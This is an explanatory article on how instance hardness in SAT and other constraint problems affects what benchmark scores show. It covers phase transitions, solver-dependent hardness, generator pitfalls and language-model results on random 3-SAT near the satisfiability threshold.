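# Instance hardness and overstated generalization in tests of AI reasoning

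## What a benchmark score says when its problems differ in hardness

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of problems with known or checkable answers. Researchers run a model on all of them and report the share it gets right, and readers usually take that share as a measure of how well the model handles that kind of problem. Many reasoning benchmarks consist of logical problems that a small program, called a generator, can produce by the thousand, such as Sudoku grids, logic puzzles, planning tasks, and routes through a graph. Each individual puzzle is an *instance*, and the kind of puzzle it belongs to is its *problem class*.

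Instances of the same class can take vastly different amounts of work to solve. In *Hard Instances on Demand*, Fravel, Koutecký and Tsitsei (2026) ran three standard programs on random logical formulas with 200 variables and 1,000 clauses, and recorded the fastest program's time for each formula. A typical formula took about a hundredth of a second. A search for hard formulas of the same size found one that took twelve seconds, roughly a thousand times as long. If most of a test's instances come from the easy end of such a range, a model can score very well and still fail nearly everything at the hard end. What can be concluded from a score therefore depends on which instances the test contains and on how hardness is defined.

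### Constraint satisfaction and Boolean satisfiability

A constraint satisfaction problem has variables, a set of allowed values for each variable, and constraints that each allow only some combinations of values. A solution gives every variable a value without breaking any constraint. In Sudoku, the variables are the 81 cells, the values are the digits 1 to 9, and the constraints forbid repeating a digit in any row, column or box.

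Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, is the version in which every variable is either true (1) or false (0). The constraints are usually written in conjunctive normal form (CNF), a list of clauses that must all hold. Each clause is a list of literals joined by "or", where a literal is a variable or its negation. A clause therefore holds if at least one of its literals is true. In 3-SAT, every clause has three literals. Using CNF loses no generality, because a standard translation turns any logical formula into it. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT*, a survey in *Communications of the ACM*, lists hardware and software verification, planning and software dependencies among the practical problems that engineers now solve in this form.

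A small formula from Marques-Silva, Lynce and Malik (2008), in *Conflict-Driven Clause Learning SAT Solvers*, is enough to show how the search for a solution goes. With ∨ for "or", ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", it reads:

(x₁ ∨ ¬x₂) ∧ (x₂ ∨ x₃) ∧ (x₂ ∨ ¬x₄) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₃ ∨ x₄)

The search starts with a guess, called a *decision*, that x₁ = 1. This makes the first clause true and settles nothing else. The next decision is x₂ = 0. Now (x₂ ∨ x₃) can be true only if x₃ = 1, and (x₂ ∨ ¬x₄) only if x₄ = 0. These are *forced assignments*, and the rule that produces them is called unit propagation. But with x₁ = 1, x₃ = 1 and x₄ = 0, every literal in the last clause is false. This is a *conflict*, meaning that no completion of the current partial assignment can satisfy the formula. The search has to *backtrack* by undoing x₂ = 0 and the assignments it forced, then try x₂ = 1. The two middle clauses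 are now true, and deciding x₃ = 0 satisfies the formula, because ¬x₃ makes the last clause true whatever value x₄ takes. The whole search took three decisions, one conflict and one backtrack.

A program that carries out such a search and returns an exact answer is called a *solver*. The procedure just described is essentially DPLL, which dates from the early 1960s. Most modern solvers, including MiniSat and its descendant Glucose, add a step called conflict-driven clause learning. After a conflict, the solver identifies the decisions that caused it and adds a clause that rules out that combination. In the example, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 together caused the conflict, so the solver would add (¬x₁ ∨ x₂). From then on, setting x₁ = 1 immediately forces x₂ = 1. This saves almost no work in a formula with four variables, but in one with thousands, a single learned clause can prevent many later dead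 ends. The solver may also jump back over several decisions at a time.

If a formula is satisfiable, the solver can stop at the first assignment that works, and anyone can check that assignment, called a *certificate*, against the clauses. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the solver has to rule out every possible assignment. A "no" without a proof is only a *verdict*, which the reader must take on trust.

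### What NP-completeness does and does not imply

In the 1970s Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently showed that SAT is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if one can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. It is NP-complete if one can also translate every other problem in NP into it in polynomial time. A method that solved every SAT instance quickly would therefore give a fast way to solve every problem in NP. Every known algorithm for an NP-complete problem needs exponential time in the worst case.

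NP-completeness describes the worst-case difficulty of a whole class of problems as its instances grow without limit, so it gives no information about any particular instance. The four-clause formula above is an instance of an NP-complete problem, yet a person can solve it with a pencil in a minute. A single instance cannot be hard in the theorist's sense because, as Fravel and colleagues point out, there is always an algorithm that stores the answer to that instance and returns it in constant time.

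We also can't infer from the label "NP-complete" how hard most instances of a problem are. *Statistical Physics of Hard Optimization Problems* (2008) notes that some or even most instances of an NP-complete problem may be easy in practice, while a problem with a polynomial-time algorithm may be very difficult. *Understanding the Empirical Hardness of NP-Complete Problems*, a review article in *Communications of the ACM*, describes a wide range of difficulty for SAT. Formulas from hardware and software verification typically have hundreds of thousands of variables, and solvers often solve them in seconds, but the same solvers can fail on handcrafted formulas with only hundreds of variables.

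The fact that a benchmark's puzzles come from an NP-complete class is no evidence that those puzzles are hard. Conversely, solving some or even many instances of an NP-complete problem does not establish the ability to solve them all. *Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices* (2017) raises this objection to claims that physical or biological processes, such as protein folding, solve NP-complete problems efficiently. The same objection applies to language models.

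### Measures of hardness, and whose hardness they measure

Complexity theory does not grade individual instances, so researchers mostly grade them by how much work a particular solver does. The relevant measures in the cases below are search-space size, decisions, backtracks, conflicts and running time. Search-space size is the number of complete assignments, which is 2ⁿ for n Boolean variables, or 16 for the formula above. Decisions, backtracks and conflicts are counts of the events shown in the worked example. Running time is measured in seconds on a stated machine and, unlike the event counts, changes with the hardware.

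Hardness, as these numbers measure it, depends on both the instance and the solver. If the solver begins the same four clauses with x₂ = 1 instead, the first clause forces x₁ = 1, the two middle clauses hold, and x₃ = 0 completes the solution after two decisions and no conflict. Only the order of the guesses has changed. Even search-space size measures the work of a particular kind of solver, one that tries every assignment, though no serious solver does this.

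The differences between real solvers are much larger. The table gives some of the times, in seconds, that Fravel and colleagues measured with a 60-second cut-off.

| Formula | Variables | MiniSat | CaDiCaL with symmetry breaking | CryptoMiniSat | Kissat | march |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 200 | 0.94 | 1.06 | 6.31 | 1.18 | 0.12 |
| Pigeonhole | 132 | >60 | 0.009 | >60 | 36.2 | 59.6 |
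| Parity (Tseitin) | 150 | >60 | 0.008 | 0.80 | 10.4 | >60 |
| Found by search | 200 | 12.0 | 17.8 | >60 | 9.2 | 0.63 |

The random formula has a ratio of clauses to variables near the satisfiability threshold, where large random formulas switch from almost always satisfiable to almost always unsatisfiable. The pigeonhole formula encodes the impossible task of fitting twelve pigeons into eleven holes, one to a hole. MiniSat cannot refute it within a minute, but CaDiCaL needs only nine thousandths of a second after a preprocessing step that exploits the problem's symmetry. The pigeonhole formula has far fewer variables than the random one, so ranking the two by search-space size would put them in the wrong order of difficulty for MiniSat.

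Running several solvers and keeping the shortest time makes measured hardness less dependent on any single program, since an instance then counts as hard only if all of them are slow. Fravel and colleagues adopted this rule for the three solvers they searched against (MiniSat, CaDiCaL with symmetry breaking, and CryptoMiniSat). The result still depends on which solvers are chosen. The solver march, which was outside that group, solved their twelve-second formula in well under a second.

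Many solvers also make random choices, so their effort on the same instance varies from run to run. *Towards an Understanding of Long-Tailed Runtimes of SLS Algorithms* (2022) studies solvers that start from a complete assignment and flip one variable at a time, and it measures a formula's hardness as the mean number of flips over 100 runs with different random seeds. An instance can seem harder than it is when it is timed only on the seeds used to find it. Fravel and colleagues found a travelling-salesperson instance that took 9.97 seconds on the seeds used in the search but 1.31 seconds on fresh ones.

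Fixing a generator's settings, such as the number of variables and clauses, apparently doesn't make its problems equally hard. *Algorithm Runtime Prediction* (Hutter, Xu and colleagues, 2012), which covers 11 algorithms and 35 distributions of instances, describes extreme variation in running time across realistic instances even at constant size. *Understanding the Empirical Hardness of NP-Complete Problems* reports that one solver's running time varied more than a hundredfold across random 3-SAT formulas with 400 variables and the same ratio of clauses to variables. Such settings change the typical hardness, but finding out how hard a given instance is requires measuring it.

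An instance that takes a given solver, such as MiniSat, a lot of work is *solver-hard*, and one that a given language model often fails is *model-hard*. Whether these are the same instances is an empirical question, and there is some reason to doubt that they are. Difficulty can also be estimated from the models' own results. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does this with item response theory, a method from educational testing. The method gives each model j an ability θⱼ and each problem i a difficulty bᵢ, and sets the probability of a correct answer to σ(θⱼ − bᵢ), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function. For most of its benchmarks, the paper fits these numbers to the results of twelve models, with up to 32 attempts per problem. Difficulty estimated this way necessarily tracks failure, because it is computed from failures. It is useful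 for describing a test, but it cannot explain why the models fail, and it cannot be used to check independently whether a solver's effort would have predicted the failures.

### The score as a weighted average

Suppose we have settled on some measure h and sorted the instances into bands by it. Let p(h) be the share of the test in band h and a(h) the model's accuracy there. The score is then

A = Σ p(h) · a(h),

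with the sum running over all bands. The shares p make up the *hardness distribution* of the test. They are the work of whoever built the test, whereas the accuracies a depend on the model, and the published score mixes the two.

A hypothetical model solves 98% of easy instances, 70% of medium ones and 10% of hard ones. On a test with 80% easy, 15% medium and 5% hard instances, it scores 0.80 × 98 + 0.15 × 70 + 0.05 × 10 = 89.4%. On a test with equal shares of each, the same model scores 59.3%. If its users' problems are 50% easy, 30% medium and 20% hard, it solves 72% of them. The table adds two other hypothetical models, with their accuracies on easy, medium and hard instances in brackets.

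| Easy / medium / hard shares | Model 1 (98, 70, 10) | Model 2 (98, 70, 60) | Model 3 (100, 85, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test: 80 / 15 / 5 | 89.4% | 91.9% | 92.8% |
| Equal shares | 59.3% | 76.0% | 61.7% |
| Workload: 50 / 30 / 20 | 72.0% | 82.0% | 75.5% |

Model 2 solves six times as many hard instances as Model 1 but scores only two and a half points higher on the test. Model 3 scores highest even though it solves no hard instances and Model 2 would serve the users much better.

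Nor can a reader calculate a model's accuracy on hard instances from its overall score. When hard instances make up 5% of a test, any score between 5% and 95% is compatible with every accuracy on the hard ones, from zero to perfect. Reporting results by hardness band would show that accuracy, provided the band is large enough. In a test of 200 problems, the hard 5% is ten problems, and a model that solves a tenth of such problems on average will solve none of those ten about one time in three. *Hardness-stratified evaluation* addresses both problems by sampling enough instances from each band and reporting each band's result separately.

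Sun and colleagues treat the same average on a continuous scale of difficulty from 0 to 1. They prove that the gap between two models on a test differs from the gap under the mix of difficulties one cares about by at most L times the distance between the two mixes. L is the fastest rate at which the gap between the models changes along the scale, and the distance is how far, on average, one would have to shift the problems along the scale to turn one mix into the other. When nobody has specified a mix, they use an even spread as the neutral default.

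Of the 25 popular benchmarks they examined, 10 lie at a distance of 0.10 or more from an even spread. For MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, the distance is 0.164. If one model's lead over another grows steadily by 50 points from the easiest problem to the hardest, L is 0.5, and the lead reported on MATH-500 can differ from the evenly weighted lead by about eight points. The distance does not show the direction of the imbalance, so it cannot establish that these benchmarks are too easy. Some benchmarks also lack problems at certain levels of hardness. HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, has none in one stretch covering about a sixth of its scale, so a model could improve there without changing its score.

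The equation holds for any division into bands, even an arbitrary one, but it is informative only if accuracy changes from band to band. In *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), annotators labelled 406 questions on Indian financial regulation easy, medium or hard by the number of reasoning steps, but accuracy fell steadily from easy to hard for only three of the twelve models. The paper treats this as a fault in the labels, which seems right, though it could equally be that the number of steps is not what makes such questions difficult for a model.

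### Three claims that a high score may have to support

The narrowest claim is that the model will do as well on new instances from the same generator with the same settings. To support it, the tester needs a large enough random sample of instances that were not in the model's training data. A score of 89.4% on 1,000 such instances has a margin of error of about two percentage points either way. The tester doesn't need to know how hard the instances are, because the new ones have the same distribution of hardness.

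The claim that the model can solve harder instances of the same class concerns a different distribution of problems, so the only relevant evidence is accuracy on those harder instances. Testing more instances from the original generator will not provide this evidence if the generator seldom produces hard ones. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2026) tested twelve language models, including GPT-5, on SAT formulas of increasing size and found that performance fell sharply as the number of variables grew. A high score on the smallest formulas would have been a poor predictor of performance on the larger ones.

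Harder instances may also differ from easier ones in kind. According to *An Atypical Survey of Typical-Case Heuristic Algorithms* (2012), modern solvers need exponential time on random formulas but can solve a huge variety of industrial ones. Engineers used them, for example, to help validate parts of Intel's Core i7 processor. The survey concludes that industrial formulas form a restricted and highly structured subset that does not behave like the average formula. A test meant to predict how a model will do on such a workload should therefore sample from the workload itself. This applies to bad results as well as good ones, since a model that fails on random formulas may still succeed on structured ones.

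The most ambitious claim is that success on one task shows an ability that extends to others. NP-completeness doesn't establish this. Any problem in NP can be translated into SAT, but the translation guarantees only that the two versions have the same answer. The only way to learn whether a model gets both right is to test it on the other task, preferably at comparable hardness. Zhang and colleagues did so by translating their formulas into vertex cover, the problem of finding a small set of points that touches every edge of a graph, and into a three-dimensional packing problem. For most models, the answers to the two versions agreed on more than 80% of instances.

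That is evidence of consistency, but not yet of ability. A model that answers "satisfiable" to every problem is perfectly consistent, and Zhang and colleagues found that many of the models they tested tended to do this. Transfer may also become harder to predict as problems get harder. *PetriBench* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about systems that change state, reports accuracy at three levels of difficulty, averaged over four categories of task. Every model's accuracy fell with each increase in difficulty, and the average became a progressively worse guide to a model's accuracy in any one category.

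## How random satisfiability tests were first drawn from easy instances

In 1979 Allen Goldberg showed that the DPLL procedure, which many papers call Davis-Putnam, solves random formulas quickly on average, even though SAT is NP-complete. Cook and Mitchell (1997), in *Finding Hard Instances of the Satisfiability Problem*, know of no earlier average-case analysis of SAT. Goldberg, Purdom and Brown (1982), in *Average Time Analyses of Simplified Davis-Putnam Procedures*, extended the work to simpler versions of the procedure. The mathematics was sound, but nearly all the formulas in Goldberg's average were easy enough to solve by random guessing, so the result showed little about SAT in general or the merits of DPLL.

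### Two ways to draw a random formula

Goldberg's generator builds each of a formula's m clauses by including each possible literal with probability p. A formula with n variables has 2n possible literals, since each variable can appear plain or negated, so clauses vary in length and average 2pn literals. For any constant p, DPLL's average time on these formulas grows no faster than mn².

In *Probabilistic Analysis of the Davis Putnam Procedure for Solving the Satisfiability Problem*, Franco and Paull (1983) traced this speed to the choice of formulas. They showed that a constant number of random guesses will satisfy such a formula with a probability that approaches 1 as n grows. Any complete assignment makes exactly n of the 2n literals true, and a clause fails only if it contains none of those n literals, which has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With 100 variables and p = 0.1, that is about one chance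 in 38,000, so a single random guess satisfies a formula of 427 such clauses about 99% of the time. The share of all possible assignments that satisfy a formula is its *satisfiability ratio*, and here it is close to 1.

The clauses in this example have 20 literals on average, which is why they are so hard to violate. A smaller p shortens them but makes formulas easy in a different way. With p = 0.015, the average clause has three literals, but about 5% of clauses have none, and an empty clause can never be true. A formula of 427 clauses would contain about 21 empty ones, so a solver could report "unsatisfiable" as soon as it found one. According to Cook and Mitchell, researchers later found methods that solve Goldberg's formulas in polynomial average time for all but a vanishingly small part of the range of settings. The exceptions lie roughly where the average clause length is slightly below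 the natural logarithm of m.

The alternative is to fix the clause length. For random 3-SAT, the generator picks three different variables for each clause and negates each variable with probability one half. A random guess satisfies one such clause with probability 7/8 and all 427 clauses with probability about 2 × 10⁻²⁵. Franco and Paull had already found that DPLL needs exponential average time on fixed-length formulas if it has to list every solution, and they suggested these formulas as more interesting to study.

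Experimenters were slow to change. In 1997, Cook and Mitchell wrote that variable-length formulas had until recently been the most popular kind in published experiments. By then many experimenters excluded clauses with fewer than two literals, but most had still worked at clause densities (ratios of clauses to variables) where the formulas were easy. A solver could consistently finish some of these formulas with two or three backtracks, even though they had thousands of variables and tens of thousands of clauses. Comparing solvers on such formulas reveals very little about which is better. Variable-length formulas also entered a public benchmark collection, where *Randomly generated instances* lists 50 that John Hooker contributed, each with 100 variables and 800 or 900 clauses.

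### The search for hard instances

Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor (1991), in *Where the Really Hard Problems Are*, asked whether hard instances of NP-complete problems cluster in a predictable place. For several problems, they varied one parameter of a generator and recorded how much work a backtracking search did at each setting. One was the Hamilton circuit problem, in which the goal is to find a closed route that visits every node of a graph once. They varied the average number of connections per node and drew 20 random graphs at each setting. The work rose sharply around the average at which circuits stop being common.

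Cheeseman and colleagues' work on graph colouring closely resembles the SAT dispute. The task is to give each node one of K colours so that no two connected nodes match, and earlier researchers had found it almost always easy on random graphs. Cheeseman and colleagues first simplified each graph. For example, they removed every node with fewer than K neighbours, because a colour will always be left over for it. Even the graphs they had built by hand to be hard became trivial. Among the random graphs that survived simplification, the effort needed to solve them peaked at about 5.4 connections per node for three colours. They concluded that earlier researchers had missed the peak because trivial instances had diluted the hard ones.

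Cheeseman and colleagues based each point on their curve for the probability that a colouring exists on only about five trials, and they plotted no points in the transition itself because the searches there took too long. They also found no direct way to generate hard SAT formulas and could produce them only by translating hard colouring problems.

Mitchell, Selman and Levesque (1992), in *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems*, generated hard random formulas by using fixed-length clauses at suitable densities. Cook and Mitchell reproduce their results for 50-variable 3-SAT formulas at densities from 1 to 8. DPLL solved most formulas very quickly below a density of about 3 and needed only moderately more work above about 6. Between these densities, in the *hard region*, the median number of recursive calls was far higher, and it peaked near the density at which half the formulas were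 satisfiable.

Hayes (1997), in *Can't Get No Satisfaction*, shows the same pattern for formulas with 10 to 50 variables, using 300 formulas at each density. With 50 variables, almost every formula of 200 clauses has a solution, and formulas of 250 clauses rarely do. The peak also grows much taller as variables are added. Cook and Mitchell cite measurements by Crawford and Auton, who used a highly tuned version of DPLL. For n variables, its work grew roughly as 2^(n/19.5) near the transition and as 2^(n/68) at higher densities. Going from 100 to 300 variables would therefore multiply the work by about 1,200 near the transition, but only by about eight at higher densities. A test that adds variables without regard to density may become only slightly harder.

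Cheeseman and colleagues also conjectured that every NP-complete problem has such a transition, with its hard instances nearby, and that problems with polynomial-time algorithms have none except at bounded sizes. Hayes gives 2-SAT as a counterexample. It has two literals per clause and can be solved in linear time, yet it has a transition, and the effort needed to solve it rises and falls in the same way. Instances near a transition can therefore be the hardest that a given generator produces and still be easy.

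The original mistake recurred even after researchers knew about transitions. The lecture *Problems with Random Problems* counts more than 40 papers over five years that drew constraint satisfaction problems from four standard random models, all of which are flawed. As the number of variables grows, almost all instances from these models become trivial, because some variable is almost certain to have each of its values ruled out by a neighbouring constraint. Only some of the experiments used instances large enough for this to matter.

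### Why effort peaks in the middle

Adding clauses to a formula makes a backtracking search harder by removing solutions, but also easier by making contradictions appear earlier. The table shows both effects for random 3-SAT with 50 variables. The last column shows roughly how many variables one can set at random before an average of one clause has all three literals false.

| Clauses | Density | Expected number of solutions | Variables set before a clause is broken |
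|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 | 1.8 billion | 22 |
| 215 | 4.3 | 380 | 17 |
| 400 | 8.0 | 0.000000007 | 14 |

At a density of 2, solutions are so plentiful that most early decisions leave many of them intact, and the solver can often find one with little or no backtracking. At a density of 8, there is almost certainly no solution, so the solver has to rule out every branch of the search, but each branch is short. A tree 14 decisions deep has at most 2¹⁴, or about 16,000, branches.

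Near a ratio of 4.3 clauses per variable, solutions are few or absent, and a branch goes on longer before it fails than it does at higher ratios. Three more levels of decisions allow eight times as many branches. Real solvers do much better than these figures because unit propagation exposes contradictions well before a clause is false, but as the ratio rises, solutions still become rarer while branches fail sooner. Hayes describes the formulas in the middle as just barely satisfiable or almost satisfiable, with many partial assignments that the solver can extend nearly to the end before they fail.

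This account is incomplete, since for some search methods the peak persists among instances with the same number of solutions, apparently because the size of the smallest contradictory part of the problem also changes. Instances above the transition are also "easy" only in comparison with others that have the same number of variables. Cook and Mitchell cite a proof by Chvátal and Szemerédi that DPLL needs exponential time, with high probability, on random 3-SAT at any constant density above the threshold. The exponent is smaller at high densities, so running time becomes impractical only at larger numbers of variables.

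### Where the threshold lies

A short calculation shows that the transition must lie below a density of about 5.19. Take any one complete assignment. A random clause on three variables can have eight patterns of negation, and exactly one of them makes all three literals false, so the assignment satisfies the clause with probability 7/8. The generator draws αn clauses independently, where α is the density, so the assignment satisfies them all with probability (7/8)^(αn). There are 2ⁿ assignments, and the expected number of solutions is therefore

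E = 2ⁿ · (7/8)^(αn) = [2 · (7/8)^α]ⁿ.

The probability that a formula has at least one solution cannot exceed the expected number of solutions, E. When α > ln 2 / ln(8/7) ≈ 5.19, the quantity in square brackets is less than 1, so E shrinks towards zero as n grows, and so does the chance that the formula is satisfiable. Mathematicians call this a *first-moment bound* because it uses only the average number of solutions.

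Below a density of 5.19, the expected number of solutions grows exponentially with the number of variables, but the bound doesn't show that most formulas have any. With 100 variables and a density of 4.27, formulas average about 220,000 solutions, although many have none, because a minority with enormous numbers of solutions pull the average up.

Mathematicians have located the threshold exactly for some clause lengths. For 2-SAT, it is at a density of 1. For k-SAT with sufficiently large k, Jian Ding, Allan Sly and Nike Sun proved in 2015 that there is a sharp threshold, meaning that as n grows, the probability that a formula is satisfiable approaches 1 just below the threshold and 0 just above it. Their proof does not cover 3-SAT, for which Cook and Mitchell give 3.003 and 4.598 as the best proven lower and upper bounds in 1997. Later proofs have narrowed that range.

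The familiar 3-SAT threshold of 4.27 clauses per variable comes from experiments and from calculations in statistical physics, and it describes very large formulas. At 50 variables, the change from satisfiable to unsatisfiable formulas is gradual, between ratios of about 4 and 5, so setting a generator to 4.27 doesn't guarantee an even split between the two. The threshold also applies to one particular generator. Cook and Mitchell report experiments in which Bayardo and Schrag made every literal occur equally often. The transition moved to about 3.6, and the formulas there were significantly harder for DPLL than ordinary random formulas at their own transition.

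### Very hard formulas in easy regions

The curves so far show medians. Gent and Walsh (1994), in *Easy problems are sometimes hard*, examined the full spread of effort and found that the hardest formulas often occurred at a different density from the one where the median peaked. They ran 1,000 formulas at each density, with clauses of varying length but at least two literals each, and counted *branches*, the end points of the solver's search tree. The table compares the density of the single hardest formula with the density where the median was highest. The 250-variable experiment used 5,000 formulas per density and a better rule for choosing the next variable.

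| Variables | Density with the hardest formula | Most branches there | Density with the highest median | Most branches there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.6 | 9,471 | 4.0 | 623 |
| 150 | 2.6 | 981,018 | 3.8 | 8,982 |
| 250 | 2.6 | 907,614 | 3.8 | 576 |

At a density of 2.6, more than 99% of the formulas were satisfiable, and most were trivial. In the 100-variable experiment, the median number of branches at that density was never above two. But a simpler version of the solver needed 350 million branches and about a week of computing for one of these formulas, considerably more than it needed for a thousand 100-variable formulas from the hard region of random 3-SAT combined.

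Such extremes also occur in random 3-SAT, but they are much rarer. Gent and Walsh had to test 100,000 formulas with 50 variables at each density to see them. The worst formula at a density of 2.0, where every formula in the sample was satisfiable, took 98,996 branches, compared with 1,238 for the worst at 4.5, where median effort was greatest. Fewer than ten in 100,000 formulas at the lower density were exceptionally hard, so fewer than one in ten tests of 1,000 formulas would include one. In another paper, *The SAT Phase Transition*, they also find that difficulty varies much more when clause lengths are mixed.

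The week-long formula took so long because of an unlucky first guess. The guess left a subproblem with no solution, and the solver used all but one of its 350 million branches to prove that. A proof with only two branches existed, but the solver didn't find it. In *The Satisfiability Constraint Gap* (1994), Gent and Walsh measured how many assignments their solver could make without guessing for each one it guessed. For 100-variable formulas of mixed clause length, the figure was 33.8 at a density of 5.2 but only 9.8 at 2.5, close to where the hardest formulas were. With few constraints, a wrong guess has few immediate consequences, and the contradiction can be hard to find among many irrelevant clauses.

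Averages are unreliable here too. With 1,000 formulas per density, the mean number of branches peaked at a density of 2.4, where it reached 62.5. With 100,000 formulas per density, it peaked at a density of 3.6, where it reached 35.0. A handful of formulas in the smaller experiment would have put the hard region in the wrong place. A benchmark report that gives only the mean effort at each density could make a whole region look hard because of a few such formulas, while the median would not reflect them at all.

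These formulas may not be hard in themselves. When Gent and Walsh renamed the variables and shuffled the clauses of the formula that a simple solver had spent a week on, the same solver found a solution on its first branch more than half the time. Cook and Mitchell add that one or more refinements of backtracking seem able to handle such instances. The formulas are certainly hard for basic DPLL, but they might be no harder than others of similar density for a different solver or a language model. Formulas near the threshold were more uniformly difficult. When Gent and Walsh shuffled the worst unsatisfiable cases from random 3-SAT, the solver's effort varied by about a factor of ten near the threshold and by a factor of ten thousand at a density of 2.0.

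### Tests with only satisfiable formulas

Around 1992 researchers began using local-search solvers, which flip one variable at a time to reduce the number of unsatisfied clauses. These solvers can find solutions to formulas far too large for DPLL, but they cannot prove that no solution exists, so they are hard to test near the threshold, where about half the formulas are unsatisfiable. Cook and Mitchell describe an experiment in which Selman, Kautz and Cohen ran the local-search solver WalkSAT on formulas with 2,000 variables and 8,480 clauses. WalkSAT solved about half of them, in roughly an hour each. This suggests that it solved most of the satisfiable ones, though Cook and Mitchell are sure it missed some. Nobody could count the misses, because complete solvers were far too slow on many such formulas, even much smaller ones.

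One remedy is to run a complete solver first and discard the unsatisfiable formulas. This works only at sizes the complete solver can handle, so testing a solver meant for larger formulas requires generators that produce satisfiable ones directly.

The obvious way to generate a satisfiable formula is to choose a hidden assignment and keep only random clauses that it satisfies. But the resulting formula reveals information about that assignment. The assignment satisfies seven of the eight negation patterns for a three-variable clause, and 12 of the 21 literals in those seven patterns agree with it. Literals in the formula therefore match the hidden assignment 57% of the time instead of 50%. A solver gains a considerable advantage by setting each variable to match the sign it appears with more often. The method is also more likely to produce formulas with many solutions, because the generator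 could have produced the same formula from any of its solutions.

Hard formulas with known solutions are possible under a standard assumption from cryptography. Russell Impagliazzo pointed out that generating them is equivalent to computing a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Cook and Mitchell give the example of multiplying two large random primes and writing clauses that describe a multiplication circuit with that product as its output. Whoever chose the primes knows a satisfying assignment, but anyone else would have to factor the product to find one. Another method is to erase some entries from a completed grid, such as a Latin square. The resulting puzzle must have a solution, and the number of erased entries helps control its hardness, much as in Sudoku.

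### Limits on efficient generators of labelled instances

These generators are attractive because they supply the correct answer along with the problem, without having to solve it. *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach* (Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster, 2020) proves a limit on such generators. A *sampler* is a randomised program that receives a length n and outputs an instance of that length with its correct yes-or-no label. It is *efficient* if it runs in polynomial time, and *complete* if every sufficiently long instance has some chance of appearing. No efficient sampler for an NP-complete problem is complete, unless NP = coNP.

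Problems in NP have short certificates for "yes" instances, and problems in coNP have them for "no" instances. Nobody has found a kind of certificate that is short for every unsatisfiable SAT formula, and most researchers believe none exists. If they are right, NP and coNP are different.

To prove this, suppose an efficient sampler could produce every unsatisfiable formula with the label "no". For each of these formulas, some sequence of coin flips would lead the sampler to output it, and that sequence must be short because the sampler runs in polynomial time. Anyone could then check that the formula is unsatisfiable by rerunning the sampler with the same flips and looking at the label. Every unsatisfiable formula would therefore have a short certificate, so NP would equal coNP.

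The same argument applies to the instances the sampler does produce. The coin flips that generated each instance certify its label, whether "yes" or "no", so the task of labelling the sampler's output is in both NP and coNP. If NP ≠ coNP, that task cannot be NP-hard, and in this sense Yehuda and colleagues call it strictly easier than the original problem. They also constructed an artificial NP-hard problem where, for any efficient sampler, the first bit of a long enough instance matches the label with high probability.

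"Easier" here refers to worst-case complexity, and not everything an efficient sampler produces is easy to solve. The multiplication formulas come from an efficient generator, and solving large ones would mean factoring large numbers. Yehuda and colleagues say that the sampled problems need not be trivial. The theorem also does not show how large the missing part of the problem is.

Their experiment trained a neural network to decide whether the results of one database query are always contained in those of another, which is an NP-complete problem. They labelled a small set of query pairs with a theorem prover, then made 99 variants of each pair through rewrites that preserve the label. After training on 15 million pairs, the network reached 94.2% accuracy on new pairs made the same way. Its accuracy was lower on the full set of 537 million possible pairs of two-part queries, where answering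 "no" every time would have scored above 90%. It fell further on a balanced set of the largest queries, though this second drop may partly reflect query size and not just the effect of the rewriting. Neither drop would have appeared in a test that used only pairs from the original procedure.

The theorem does not cover tests whose labels come from an exact solver. A generator can quickly draw a random 3-SAT formula, and it can produce every formula of a given size, but it doesn't supply the label. A solver can, but it takes exponential time in the worst case, so the whole procedure is not an efficient sampler. Yehuda and colleagues consider this impractical for training sets of millions of instances, but a test needs far fewer. MiniSat took about a second on the 200-variable random formula that Fravel and colleagues timed, and at that rate it would label a thousand in about a quarter of an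 hour. Language model tests that use formulas near the threshold can therefore get their labels from a solver.

The exemption disappears if the tester discards every formula that the solver doesn't finish within a fixed time limit. The procedure is then efficient again, but it leaves out the formulas that are hard for that solver. Without a time limit, the test can include any formula, but this alone doesn't make the test hard. Goldberg's generator could also produce any formula, but it almost never produced the hardest ones.

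## Language models on random 3-SAT near the satisfiability threshold

Random 3-SAT is a convenient test for language models because a generator can produce any number of new formulas, a solver can label them exactly, and researchers already know how clause density affects the solver's effort. In *Can Large Language Models Reason?*, Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2024) gave such formulas to GPT-4 Turbo and found that its accuracy fell to about 10% near the threshold. They concluded that language models could not do the reasoning that 3-SAT requires. In *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (2025), they repeated the experiment with newer models, and one of these, DeepSeek R1, did so much better that they changed their conclusion.

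### Menu puzzles with at most ten variables

Both papers drew on a pool of 60,000 random formulas with 3 to 10 variables and densities from 1 to 11. The 2025 experiments used about 5,000 formulas. MiniSat labelled each one as satisfiable or unsatisfiable, and another program counted its solutions. The models received the formulas either as lists of numbered literals or as menu puzzles. In a menu puzzle, each variable is a dish and each clause is a diner, who is pleased if the order includes a dish they like or leaves out a dish they dislike. In the *decision* version, the model must say only whether some order would please every diner. In the *search* version, it must give such an order, or two empty lists if there is none.

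On the search version, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 all did well at low and high densities, but their accuracy fell to about 10% in the hard region. Adding three worked examples to the prompt did not help there. DeepSeek R1, a *reasoning model* trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, was more accurate in the hard region than the other models were in the easy ones. The other models did better on formulas with a higher satisfiability ratio, the share of all possible assignments that satisfy the formula, while R1's accuracy was about the same at every ratio.

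Hazra and colleagues explain these results by arguing that formulas in the easy regions have statistical features that a model can exploit without reasoning. For example, a very long formula is probably unsatisfiable. Near the threshold such features are weak or missing, so the model has to work through many dependent steps, which most models do badly. If they are right, R1's success there suggests that it had learned to search.

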